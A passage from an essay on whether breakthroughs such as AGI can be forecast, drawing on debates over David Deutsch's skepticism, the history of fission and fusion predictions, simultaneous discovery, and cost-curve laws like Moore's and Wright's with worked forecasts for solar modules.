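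The results of 2025 and 2026 do not seem to have changed Deutsch's view. The University of Oxford's *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence* programme lists him as the speaker at a discussion on 30 July 2026 called "Limitations of the LLM Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence". That was about two months after OpenAI's model settled the Erdős problem about distances, and nearly four months before the Riemann proof.

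In The Indian Express' *When machines do math*, a mathematician recalls assuming three years earlier that language models could not think originally about mathematics, and says the assumption "has not aged well". Another mathematician takes a view closer to Deutsch's in CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’*, which appeared after the Riemann proof. The writer doubts that current AI could have asked the questions behind compressed sensing, a method that lets MRI machines build an image from far fewer scans.

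Deutsch looks for a theory rather than achievements, so he would not count any theorem an AI proves as a sign of AGI. His position is consistent, but it does not account for the possibility that engineers might produce creativity before anyone can explain it. Evolution produced human creativity without a theory of it, and Deutsch told Sana's interviewers that creativity evolved for a different purpose, passing on culture. Many forecasters also define AGI differently, by the work a machine can do, and that milestone could arrive before the theory Deutsch is waiting for.

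### Forecasting without the mechanism

The simplest reply to Deutsch is that a hazard rate does not require any account of how the breakthrough will come about. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) applies a version of this to people who think that AGI is far off because it needs a new paradigm. The article uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted a years will probably last about as long again:

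chance that it lasts at least s more years = a / (a + s).

After a years without an advance of a given size, the chance of waiting more than s further years is one half when s equals a, and three quarters when s is a third of a. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, so nine years had passed without an advance as large. That gives a median wait of nine more years for the next one, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which the article dates to 2010, the median wait is 16 more years, with a 25% chance that it comes within about five.

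This is a timing forecast, and it contains nothing about what the new paradigm will be. But it depends heavily on the starting point. Someone who shares Deutsch's view that language models don't lead to artificial general intelligence could start counting in 1950, when Alan Turing published his paper on whether machines can think. The median wait would then be 76 years, with a 25% chance that the new paradigm arrives within about 25 years.

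Deutsch would probably answer that any such rule assumes the future will resemble the past. In "Creative Blocks" he recalled seeing, for thousands of days in a row, calendars on which the year began with 19, until one day it began with 20. The change did not surprise him, because he understood how calendars work. He made a related objection, to Walker, about the philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison of inventing technologies to drawing beads from an urn in which a few black ones would destroy civilisation. Deutsch said every harmless discovery removes black beads, because it makes people better able to cope with dangerous discoveries. Similarly, a discovery can change how quickly later ones come, so past rates may be a poor guide.

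Deutsch would add that nobody knows which parts of the future new knowledge will affect. Even a prediction of Mars's orbit would fail if people learned how to move the planet and chose to do it. This is a serious problem for anyone who extends a trend on the assumption that no new idea will disturb it.

But the Mars example also counts against his claim. Deutsch said that it would take extreme changes in the human condition for people to affect Mars, whereas they are already affecting the atmosphere. He was judging one event much less likely than another, although new knowledge could affect both. If people can make that comparison, they can also estimate a rough probability for a breakthrough by comparing it with events of known probability, such as drawing an ace from a pack.

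Another reply uses a chess example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. An amateur playing the former world champion Garry Kasparov cannot foresee his moves, because anyone who could would play as well as he does, but the amateur can still be nearly certain of losing. The expected score can be calculated from chess ratings. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 10 points out of every 11.

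Kasparov's best moves were new ideas, and his opponents could forecast the result without foreseeing them. This disproves the general principle that people who cannot foresee new ideas cannot foresee their effects. A defender of Deutsch can fairly reply that this is an ordinary prediction, because chess has fixed rules and three possible results, and anyone can explain why a stronger player tends to win. Nobody has a rating for how likely a research group is to find an idea that may not exist, which limits how far the chess example applies. A forecaster needs a record of how often similar efforts have succeeded, and for breakthroughs such records are thin.

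### Hattiangadi and Häggström

In November 2026 two researchers at the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm disagreed about a similar argument. One of them, the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi, had said in a video that there is no basis for claims that AI will probably be smarter than people by 2030. She said the forecast depends on recursive self-improvement, in which machines build better machines. But nobody can say exactly what operations a machine would need to perform to build one smarter than us, she argued, because anyone who could would already have built it. She concluded that the idea was purely speculative and that people should not be concerned about it.

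Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, answers that her argument is not specific to AI and applies to every technology that does not exist yet, since nobody knows exactly how to build any of them. If it were right, economists would have no rational basis for forecasting growth, because they expect growth to come mainly from new and improved technology. He adds that the same reasoning would have supported Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power in 1933, and that by this reasoning there would have been no justification for the letter in which Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs in 1939.

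Häggström's reply defeats the argument as Hattiangadi stated it. If ignorance of the exact design were enough to make concern irrational, it would be irrational for governments to prepare for a weapon before somebody had built one. But Häggström's growth example is weaker than his nuclear ones. Economists have long records of economic growth and can extend a trend without predicting any particular invention, so Hattiangadi could accept their forecasts as routine progress and still reject forecasts of a single unprecedented event.

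Her premise also fits machine learning badly. Engineers do not write down the operations by which a language model proves a theorem. They train the model, and often cannot explain afterwards how it works. So people can build a system that does something without first knowing how it is done. Whether they can build one smarter than themselves by 2030 is a separate question, which Häggström leaves open. He points to technical studies of whether automated AI research would speed itself up as evidence on that question.

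### No probability and low probability

Häggström notes that Hattiangadi's conclusion could mean either that the chance of AI smarter than people by 2030 is too small to matter, or that people should ignore the possibility whatever its chance. Her premise, that nobody knows how to build such a machine, establishes neither. At most it supports a claim like Deutsch's, that nobody can justify any probability, and someone who holds that view cannot also call the event unlikely.

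The difference matters for decisions. Suppose preparing for an event costs £1 million and would prevent £1 billion of damage if the event happened. On average, preparing pays if the chance of the event is above 0.1%. To justify doing nothing on these grounds, a government needs a reason to think the chance is lower. "Nobody knows how to build it" is not such a reason, because nobody knew how to build an atomic bomb in early 1938, and the United States tested one in 1945.

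A middle position is to give a range of probabilities. Someone might hold that the evidence for a breakthrough by 2030 fits any probability from 1% to 40% and favours none of them. This range still rules out both confident dismissal and confident expectation. On Deutsch's view, the range for a true breakthrough would run from 0 to 100%, which supports the unconcerned no more than the alarmed.

Deutsch's statements about AGI are mostly consistent with this distinction. He has said that he sees no sign of AGI and cannot tell whether it will come slowly or fast. When he calls it inevitable, he goes further than his argument allows. Universality shows that an AGI program is possible, but people will write it only if they keep creating knowledge for long enough, and Deutsch says that most past civilisations did not.

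## Nuclear fission and nuclear fusion

Nuclear energy is Deutsch's main example of something that a forecaster in 1900 could not have foreseen. But over the next four decades physicists often argued about it, and some gave dates or odds that we can now check. Fission releases nuclear energy by splitting a heavy nucleus, such as uranium, and fusion by joining light ones, such as hydrogen. In both cases the products weigh slightly less than the original nuclei, and the missing mass becomes energy.

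Physicists foresaw fusion years before anyone achieved it, but fission surprised nearly all of them. They still had a working fission reactor four years after discovering fission, while nobody has yet built a fusion power station.

### Forecasts before 1933

Physicists learned early that atoms hold a great deal of energy. In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that a sample of radium stays slightly warmer than its surroundings. In 1904 Ernest Rutherford wrote that every element probably held a similar store of energy, but nobody knew how to release it at will.

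*Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) collects four decades of opinions on whether people would learn to use atomic energy. The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote in 1922 that they certainly would, perhaps soon and perhaps after a century. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane expected in 1924 that they would do so only after travelling to the Moon. Vernadsky's range included the actual date but was too wide to plan by. Haldane had the order wrong, since the atomic bomb came 24 years before the first Moon landing.

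The closest predicted dates came from H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), whose plot the physicist Leo Szilard summarised in *England 1933* (1967), a transcript of his recollections. Wells put the discovery of artificial radioactivity in 1933 and a world war with atomic bombs in 1956. Frédéric and Irène Joliot-Curie made the discovery in early 1934, and the first bombs exploded in 1945. But Wells had no method for choosing the years, and many novelists have invented dates.

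### The "moonshine" speech and the chain reaction

On 11 September 1933 Rutherford told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that people who hoped to get power from atoms were talking moonshine. Accounts differ on how far he qualified the claim. In *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), *Nature*'s report of the meeting, he dismisses such hopes without qualification. In the version that Badash and colleagues quote, he limits the remark to "the means at present at our disposal" and to present knowledge. A 1939 biography has him adding that scientists were unlikely ever to control atomic energy to a commercially useful extent. He was right about the means available in 1933, but the long-term prediction was wrong.

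Rutherford had good reasons for doubt. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, working in his laboratory, had split lithium nuclei with fast protons. Each split released about 17 million electron volts (a unit of energy used for single particles), but only about one proton in 100 million hit a nucleus. With protons of one million electron volts, the experimenters put in about six million times as much energy as they got out, a gap that better aim could not plausibly close.

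A well-informed forecaster could therefore have said that the energy was real, that no known process would release it with a net gain, and that only a new process would help. The forecaster would have had little basis for predicting a date except a rule such as Lindy's law. Thirty years had passed since Curie and Laborde's measurement, so the rule gave a 30/(30 + 12), or 71%, chance of waiting at least 12 more years, and a 29% chance of success within 12 years. The first bomb exploded a little under 12 years later. One event can't show that 29% was right, but it was a better forecast than "never".

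Szilard, who had fled Germany that spring, read about the speech in London. As he crossed a street, it occurred to him that some element might give off two neutrons for each one it absorbed. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates this idea to the day after the speech, 12 September, but Szilard remembered only that it came between August and October. Neutrons carry no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them. One neutron would produce two, two would produce four, and about eighty doublings would be enough to split a kilogram of uranium.

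Szilard had described the milestone but did not know which element would work, or whether any would. He suspected beryllium because physicists were using a wrong value for the mass of helium, which made beryllium appear unstable. He then wanted to hire someone to test all 92 elements, which he thought would cost £2,000. The chemist Chaim Weizmann tried to raise the money but failed. Szilard kept looking, but according to Physics Today (1976), he had not quite reached uranium when others discovered fission.

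In late 1938, Leo Szilard, who had thought harder about nuclear energy than anyone else, finished experiments that ruled out indium, his last promising candidate for a chain reaction. He gave up, and on 21 December he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent on the process. A few days earlier, two chemists in Berlin had found evidence that uranium splits, the discovery that made nuclear energy possible.

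### Four years of misread results

Physicists could have found fission in 1934, when Enrico Fermi's group in Rome fired neutrons at uranium and detected several new kinds of radioactivity. Many of the radioactive substances produced this way were fragments of split uranium nuclei, but the obvious explanation at the time was that uranium had absorbed neutrons and turned into heavier elements that don't occur in nature. Newspapers announced the new elements, although Fermi thought it too early to claim them. Chemists in Berlin and Paris spent the next four years sorting as many as sixteen radioactive substances, ten of them supposedly heavier than uranium.

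Anyone who relied on the experts in 1934 would have forecast a series of new elements and no new source of energy. The German chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nucleus might have broken into several large pieces, but nobody tested the idea. As Badash and colleagues explain, in decades of experiments nobody had seen a nucleus lose anything bigger than an alpha particle, which is two protons and two neutrons. The experts relied on a natural reference class, all the nuclear reactions anyone had observed, and it misled them. They already had the mass measurements needed to calculate that splitting a uranium nucleus would release energy.

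Expert opinion even moved in the wrong direction. In January 1936 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr said that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote the practical use of atomic energy seemed. But in the same month Rutherford said that slow neutrons opened new possibilities, if only someone could find a way to make them in quantity using little energy. He had correctly identified what was missing, and he died in 1937, before anyone found it.

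### When the bomb became possible to schedule

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that their uranium experiments had produced barium, an element little more than half as heavy as uranium. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out over Christmas that the nucleus had split in two and released about 200 million electron volts. Fission could lead to power or a bomb only if the fragments also gave off neutrons.

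Fermi, by then at Columbia University in New York, called a chain reaction a remote possibility. When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said 10%. Rabi objected that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". The figure rests on the memory of Szilard, who told the story long afterwards in his *Reminiscences*, in *The Intellectual Migration*. On 3 March 1939, Szilard and Walter Zinn tested uranium for neutrons and found some in one afternoon.

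In April Bohr argued that a bomb was still out of reach, because separating enough uranium-235, the rare form that splits most easily, would take a country's entire effort. He was roughly right about the scale of the work, which eventually cost the United States about $2 billion, but wrong to assume that no country would make that effort.

From then on, forecasters could list the remaining steps and estimate how long each would take. Arthur Compton's *Report of the Uranium Committee* gave the US National Academy of Sciences a schedule in May 1941. Britain's MAUD Committee (1941), which studied whether a uranium bomb was feasible, gave another. On 2 December 1942 Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first reactor. Thirteen days later, *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs*, by the American project's supervisors, the Military Policy Committee (1942), gave graded chances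 of having a bomb by different dates. The last schedule shown here is from the project's head, Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*.

| Date and forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| May 1941, Compton | Chain reaction perhaps within 18 months, given enough support | December 1942, about 18½ months later |
| May 1941, Compton | Bombs hardly before 1945 | First test on 16 July 1945 |
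| 1941, MAUD Committee | Material for a first bomb by the end of 1943, barring major surprises | Uranium bomb ready in summer 1945 |
| December 1942, Military Policy Committee | Monthly production: a tiny chance before June 1944, a somewhat better one before January 1945, a good one by mid-1945 | Three bombs exploded in July and August 1945 |
| April 1945, Groves | Plutonium test in early July, uranium bomb about 1 August | Test on 16 July, uranium bomb dropped on 6 August |

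Most of these forecasts were far closer than any made before 1939, though luck helped. Compton's committee counted on prompt support, but the government did not make the work an all-out effort until around the end of 1941. The committee's date was good even though it wrongly considered graphite, which Fermi's reactor used to slow neutrons, less promising than beryllium or heavy water.

The forecasters did much worse on cost. The MAUD Committee expected a plant that separated a kilogram of uranium-235 a day to cost about £5 million, or some $20 million. By December 1942 the Americans estimated that a plant with the same output would cost $150 million.

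Some of the remaining work also needed new ideas. Szilard says in *America 1938 through November 1940* (1967) that neither he nor Fermi had realised a reactor would make a new element, now called plutonium, that might undergo fission. The physicist Louis Turner pointed this out in a letter. Plutonium later turned out to give off too many stray neutrons for the simplest kind of bomb, in which a gun fires one piece of material into another. The project's scientists had to learn to crush a ball of plutonium with explosives instead, and Groves admitted that difficulties with this method had ended his hope of a weapon by late spring.

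The schedule held despite such surprises partly because the Americans funded several methods at once. Groves recalled that in 1942 they expected at least one of the three main methods of making bomb material to fail. If three methods each have a 50% chance of working, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. Funding several methods can therefore make a date more predictable even when nobody can predict which one will work.

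The forecasts also depended on that money. The Military Policy Committee wrote that without the highest priority for materials and staff, it was "absolutely impossible to predict" a date. Germany, without such support, never came close to a bomb, although its scientists knew as much about fission in early 1939 as anyone and its army had a nuclear research office by that summer.

### Why fusion is harder to start

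Fusion had the opposite history. The astronomer Arthur Eddington suggested in 1920 that stars shine by turning hydrogen into helium. In 1922 the chemist Francis Aston calculated that the hydrogen in a pint of water could drive the liner Mauretania across the Atlantic and back. In 1934, the same year that Fermi's group missed fission, Rutherford, Mark Oliphant and Paul Harteck fused heavy hydrogen in the laboratory, though they used more energy than they released.

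Physicists lacked a way to keep a fusion reaction going. A neutron can enter a uranium nucleus at room temperature, but hydrogen nuclei repel each other because they are positively charged. The fuel must be hotter than 100 million degrees for enough of them to fuse, and it loses heat quickly.

In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out how well a machine must hold that heat. The usual fuel is an equal mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Each fusion makes a neutron, which escapes, and a helium nucleus, which stays and heats the fuel with its energy E of 3.5 million electron volts. Let n be the number of fuel nuclei per cubic metre, T the temperature, and ⟨σv⟩ a measure of how readily the nuclei fuse at that temperature. Then

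heating by fusion = (n²/4) × ⟨σv⟩ × E.

The fuel holds heat of 3nT per cubic metre. If τ is the confinement time, roughly how long the heat would take to leak away, the loss is 3nT/τ. The fuel ignites, meaning that fusion alone keeps it hot, when the heating at least matches the loss:

nτ ≥ 12T / (⟨σv⟩ × E).

At the most useful temperatures ⟨σv⟩ grows roughly as T². Multiplying both sides by T therefore leaves a right-hand side that hardly changes with temperature:

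n × T × τ ≥ about 3 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³,

where a keV is a thousand electron volts, or about 12 million degrees. The left-hand side is the triple product. In plain terms, the fuel must be dense enough, hot enough and well enough insulated, and more of one can make up for less of another. A magnetic machine might hold 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, far thinner than air, at 14 keV. It would need a confinement time of about two seconds. A laser can instead crush a pellet of fuel to many times the density of lead, and the fuel then needs to hold together for much less than a billionth of a second.

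### Forecasts of fusion

The first large release of fusion energy came from the hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission bomb to set off fusion. In October 1949 scientists advising the US Atomic Energy Commission, under Robert Oppenheimer, judged that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing one within five years. Nobody had a workable design until Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller found one in early 1951, and the United States tested it in November 1952.

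This single case shows that it is possible to give sensible odds on a breakthrough. The advisers opposed building the weapon, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate its prospects.

Forecasts of fusion power have done worse. In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted that people would find a way to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. In January 1958 Cockcroft, by then head of Britain's atomic research centre, said he was 90% certain that neutrons from a machine called ZETA came from fusion in hot gas. Within months his colleagues showed that he was wrong. As with Fermi's uranium, experts had mistaken a real signal for the one they were looking for.

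Hot gas also leaked out of magnetic fields much faster than theorists had expected. Prospects improved in 1968, when Soviet physicists reported good results from the tokamak, a ring-shaped magnetic machine. A British team confirmed the temperatures the next year. From then until the 1990s, researchers roughly doubled the triple product every two years.

By 1976, planners thought they could treat fusion power as routine progress. That year the US Energy Research and Development Administration published a plan that tied the date of a demonstration power plant to the budget. With the largest useful budget, the plant would run in 1990. With smaller budgets, the date slipped to 1993, 1998 or 2005, and at the existing level of spending the plant would never run. In 1980 Congress passed a law that aimed for a plant by about 2000 but did not provide the money. By the 1990s American spending, after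 inflation, was below the level at which the plan had projected that a plant would never run.

Like the Military Policy Committee's 1942 forecast, the plan gave dates that depended on government funding. The government provided the money in the 1940s but not in the 1970s, so only the 1942 forecast can be checked.

A forecaster who wants an unconditional date has to predict the funding too, and physicists are not especially good at predicting what Congress will do. Suppose the 1976 planners had a 60% chance of meeting the 1998 date if Congress gave them the money, and no chance otherwise. If there was a 10% chance that Congress would fund them, the forecast should have been a 6% chance of meeting the date.

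### Missing knowledge and missing money

The clearest case of missing knowledge is the National Ignition Facility in California, which fires 192 laser beams at a tiny capsule of fuel. Construction finished in 2009, and the laboratory planned to reach ignition by the end of September 2012. The laboratory had the lasers, staff and budget, but the capsules collapsed unevenly and the shell mixed into the fuel in ways the simulations had not predicted.

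The laboratory achieved ignition on 5 December 2022, ten years late. The lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target, and the fusion reactions released 3.15 megajoules. The lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid, so the result was a scientific milestone but far from a working power station. In April 2025 the laboratory got 8.6 megajoules from a shot that delivered 2.08.

Short-range forecasts had become good by then. Before the December 2022 shot, a model that combined simulations with the results of earlier shots put the chance of ignition above 70%. A shot in August 2021 had released 1.3 megajoules and nearly succeeded, so the model was predicting a modest improvement.

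Money and organisation explain more of the delay for magnetic machines. In 1997 the Joint European Torus in Britain briefly produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating. Larger tokamaks hold heat longer, so the next step was to build a bigger one. In 2006 seven partners, including the European Union, the United States and China, agreed to build ITER in France, and they expected to start it up in about 2016. They divided the work of making the parts, and some parts arrived late or faulty. In 2024 ITER's managers announced a schedule under which research would begin in 2034 and work with deuterium and tritium in 2039.

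Nearly all of Bhabha's error therefore came from missing knowledge, because in 1955 no machine held heat well enough to be worth scaling up with more money. Funding explains much more of the error in the 1976 plan, but the plan's dates were probably too early even for a well-funded programme. The ignition facility lost a decade even though it was fully funded. Engineers also still have to show that a power plant can make its own tritium and that its walls can withstand years of neutron bombardment.

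People often joke that fusion is always thirty years away. A constant hazard rate of about 2.3% a year would keep the median wait at thirty years, but a forecaster who relies on a constant rate ignores results along the way. The forecast should have shortened as the triple product rose and lengthened when larger machines were not built.

By late 2026 no fusion plant had supplied electricity to a grid. Private fusion companies had raised almost $10 billion by mid-2025, and some have committed to early dates. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, near Boston, has set 2027 as its target for getting more fusion energy out of its SPARC tokamak than it puts into the fuel. Helion, in Washington State, agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with fusion power from 2028.

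### Simultaneous discovery

Once physicists knew that uranium splits, the next discovery was close enough for Szilard to predict who else might make it. He thought Fermi and Frédéric Joliot-Curie were most likely to look for neutrons from fission, and on 2 February 1939 he wrote to Joliot-Curie in Paris to suggest that they keep any such result secret. The French team published the result in Nature on 18 March, two weeks after Szilard and Zinn found the neutrons in their own experiment. Fermi's group also found them independently.

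Such coincidences are common. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, and asked whether inventions were inevitable. Robert Merton argued in 1961 that simultaneous discovery is the normal pattern in science, and that many discoveries that appear to have been made once had rivals who stopped when they learned someone else had succeeded first. He and Elinor Barber studied 264 cases of simultaneous discovery. Two people had made the discovery in 179 of them, three in 51, four in 17, and more than four in the rest.

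This suggests that discoveries become ripe when the necessary tools and ideas exist, so their timing isn't arbitrary. But chance alone would produce much the same numbers. Suppose each possible discovery attracts successful attempts at random, one on average. The chance of exactly k successes is then e⁻¹/k!, by the Poisson formula. Scaled to the 247 cases with two, three or four discoverers, the formula predicts about 174, 58 and 15, close to the real counts. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price made this comparison in 1963. The formula fails for larger groups. It predicts fewer than one discovery with six discoverers, while Merton's list has eight.

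The same formula gives a 37% chance that nobody makes a given discovery. So even a long list of simultaneous discoveries is consistent with many others that were ripe but missed, since a missed discovery can't be listed until someone makes it.

In 2026 the science writer Matt Ridley wrote that inventions look inevitable in hindsight, yet hardly anyone predicts them. He counts 21 people with good claims to have invented the light bulb, largely independently of one another. He also sat on a House of Lords committee whose 2018 report on AI did not contain the phrase "large language model", four years before ChatGPT appeared.

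Ridley suggests several explanations. Knowledge is spread among so many people that no single expert has enough to predict well. People also tend to overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. He also draws on chaos theory, which shows that tiny events can have huge consequences. This last explanation fits the evidence poorly, because independent inventors keep arriving at the same inventions, which they would not do if tiny events decided what was invented.

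A simpler answer is that ripeness depends on an earlier step, and people looking back already know when that step happened. Ridley writes that once people had electricity, the light bulb was inevitable. Humphry Davy made a metal strip glow with an electric current at the start of the nineteenth century, but a bulb that lasted long enough to sell came only around 1880, after vacuum pumps improved. Frederick de Moleyns, one of Ridley's 21 inventors, patented a lamp in 1841. A forecaster who correctly predicted that year that the light bulb was inevitable would still have waited nearly forty years for one that could be sold.

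Fission shows the same problem over a shorter period. Fermi's group was splitting uranium nuclei with neutrons by 1934, so the discovery was ripe by any standard in hindsight. Yet recognising fission took more than four years, and a forecaster in 1934 could not have known whether someone would identify the fragments the next month or in ten years. In January 1939, by contrast, anyone who had heard the news from Berlin could expect several laboratories to check within weeks whether uranium releases neutrons when it splits.

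## Cost curves and Moore's law

In 1975, anyone who extended the past growth of fusion's triple product would have forecast the next fifteen years well without knowing how the next machine would work. Many other technologies have improved as steadily, some for much longer. Their records are the best evidence that people can forecast progress without foreseeing inventions. Forecasters can also use such trends to predict dates, for example by calculating when a price that falls by a known percentage each year will reach a given level.

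### Moore's law and Wright's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed that the number of components on a chip had doubled about once a year and had reached about 60. He predicted that this trend would continue for ten years, reaching 65,000 components in 1975. Moore later recalled that the industry managed nine of the ten doublings, which means the number grew about five-hundredfold and his forecast was too high by a factor of two. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years, and chipmakers kept roughly to that pace for about four decades.

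Economists now use the name Moore's law for any technology whose cost per unit falls by a fixed percentage a year:

cost after t years = cost today × exp(−μt)

Here μ is the yearly rate of decline. If μ is 0.10, the cost falls by about 9.5% a year and halves about every seven years.

Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, proposed a different rule in 1936. He linked cost to the total number of units that manufacturers have ever made:

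cost of unit number x = cost of the first unit × x^(−w)

Each doubling of total output multiplies the unit cost by 2^(−w). Wright estimated that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20% with each doubling, which corresponds to a w of about 0.32. Going from 1,000 aircraft to 2,000 therefore reduces the labour per aircraft by the same percentage as going from one to two.

Under Moore's law, cost falls as time passes, whatever anyone does. Under Wright's law, cost falls as people learn by making things, so a government could bring a price down sooner by buying more.

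Yet the two laws are hard to tell apart, as the economist Devendra Sahal pointed out. If total output x grows exponentially at a rate g, so that x = exp(gt), Wright's formula becomes exp(−wgt), which is Moore's law with μ = w × g. For example, if output doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls by about 7% a year, and we can't tell from the cost record alone whether time or output was responsible.

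### Testing the laws on old data

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both laws on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of records. They used hindcasting, which means making a forecast from a past date using only earlier data, then comparing it with what happened. They also tested four variants, including one in which cost depends on each year's output instead of the running total.

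Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula combining the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison. Differences between technologies mattered about ten times as much as differences between laws, so knowing which technology is being forecast, such as beer or computer memory, helps more than choosing the right formula.

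Total output had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, which explains why the two laws did about equally well. Wright's law also had an advantage because its hindcasts used a known level of output, while someone forecasting the cost in 2040 would have to forecast output too. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017) repeated the comparison with a different statistical method and again found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one law led to a large error, the other usually missed in the same direction by a similar amount.

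### How fast forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress*, derived a formula for how far off a cost forecast is likely to be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that each year it changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock with mean zero and variance σ². The shocks are permanent, so an unusually large fall in cost in one year lowers the starting point for every later year.

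The error in a forecast τ years ahead comes from two sources. One is the future shocks. Each adds σ² to the variance, so τ of them add

σ² × τ.

The other is that the forecaster doesn't know the true drift and must estimate it by averaging the changes over m past years. That average has a variance of σ²/m. The forecast applies the estimated drift τ times, which multiplies its error by τ and its variance by τ²:

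σ² × τ²/m.

Past shocks cause one error and future shocks cause the other, so the errors are independent and their variances add up:

variance of the forecast error ≈ σ² × (τ + τ²/m).

The first term dominates for short forecasts, but the second is larger once τ exceeds m. With five years of data, a forecast 5 years ahead has a variance of 10σ², and one 20 years ahead has a variance of 100σ². With 20 years of data, the variance of the 20-year forecast falls to 40σ².

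Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with more than 6,000 hindcasts for 53 technologies, including transistors, milk, beer and many industrial chemicals. Each hindcast used only six years of prices to forecast up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon τ much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large as expected because the shocks are not independent. A year of unusually fast progress tends to follow another. After they corrected for this, the predicted spread of errors matched the actual spread well, though progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast beyond about eleven years.

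The sample probably makes the method look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, among them crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity. They chose which ones to drop with the whole record in hand. A forecaster in 1965 might well have included nuclear electricity, but its cost rose. For several decades, experts' forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three.

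### A forecast for solar modules

Solar modules, the panels that turn sunlight into electricity, cost about $1,910 per watt of capacity in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. From 33 yearly price changes, Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.10 and a σ of 0.15. The formula then gives this forecast for 2024, 11 years ahead:

median price = 0.82 × exp(−0.10 × 11) = $0.27

variance of log price = 0.15² × (11 + 11²/33) = 0.33

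The standard deviation is the square root of 0.33, or about 0.57. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations either way, which means multiplying or dividing the median by about 3.1. This gives a range of $0.09 to $0.84. Correcting for related shocks widens it to between $0.06 and about $1.24.

In 2024 Chinese manufacturers were exporting standard modules for about 10 cents a watt, or 7 to 8 cents in 2013 dollars. The median forecast was three to four times that price. The actual price fell just below the simple range but inside the corrected one, which gave a price this low about a one in twenty chance. Part of the gap may be temporary, because Chinese companies had built too many factories and many were selling at a loss. American buyers, who faced tariffs, paid more than twice as much.

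The same method can forecast when a milestone will be reached. Farmer and Lafond imagined a rival technology that cost a third as much as solar in 2013 and was not getting any cheaper. Solar would be expected to catch up in about 11 years (ln 3 / 0.10), so the chance that it would be cheaper by 2024 was about 50%. At Chinese export prices, solar was much cheaper than the imagined rival by 2024.

Other solar forecasts did worse. Nagy and colleagues used prices up to 2009 to forecast that electricity from household solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a likely range of 3 to 12. By 2020 large solar farms were producing electricity at about 6 cents, but American rooftop systems typically cost at least twice that. Labour, permits and wiring make up much of the cost of a rooftop system, and their costs have fallen much more slowly than module prices.

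Farmer and Lafond also extrapolated the growth in solar production, though they warned that output departs from exponential growth more than cost does. On this trend, solar would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. In 2024 it supplied about 7% of the world's electricity and a much smaller share of its energy, so the forecast will be far too high. They contrasted it with an optimistic International Energy Agency scenario in which solar modules would supply 16% of electricity in 2050. That scenario now looks too cautious.

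### Why many small inventions make a smooth curve

Moore's law and Wright's law can work without identifying any of the inventions that keep costs falling, because the total of many small, independent improvements is much more predictable than any one of them.

Suppose engineers run 400 projects a year to make a product cheaper, and each has a 10% chance of cutting the product's cost by 0.25%. No one can predict which projects will succeed, but on average 40 will, and the cost will fall by about 10%. The standard deviation of the number of successes is √(400 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 6, so in about 19 years out of 20 the cost will fall by between 7% and 13%.

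Suppose instead that there are only four projects, each with a 10% chance per year of cutting the cost by a quarter. The average fall is about the same, but in two years out of three the cost doesn't fall.

Real cost curves fluctuate much more than the example with 400 projects. The example's σ would be about 0.015, and Farmer and Lafond's estimate for solar modules is ten times that. Independent projects can't produce such large swings, so the shocks must affect the whole industry at once. In the 2000s, for instance, module prices rose for several years as materials became more expensive.

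When a technology improves faster, its yearly cost changes also vary more, which makes its future cost harder to forecast. DNA sequencing became about 57% cheaper each year, transistors about 39% and milk only about 2%, but forecasts for sequencing were far less certain than those for milk. Farmer and Lafond suggest that there may be a trade-off between risk and return, as with investments, but offer no firm explanation.

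### The research effort behind Moore's law

In the example, the curve stays smooth only if engineers keep starting 400 projects a year and the projects stay as fruitful. Research projects on computer chips have become less fruitful. In the 2020 paper "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues estimated the research effort behind Moore's law by dividing chip companies' research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers. By 2014, doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The number of transistors kept growing by about 35% a year throughout.

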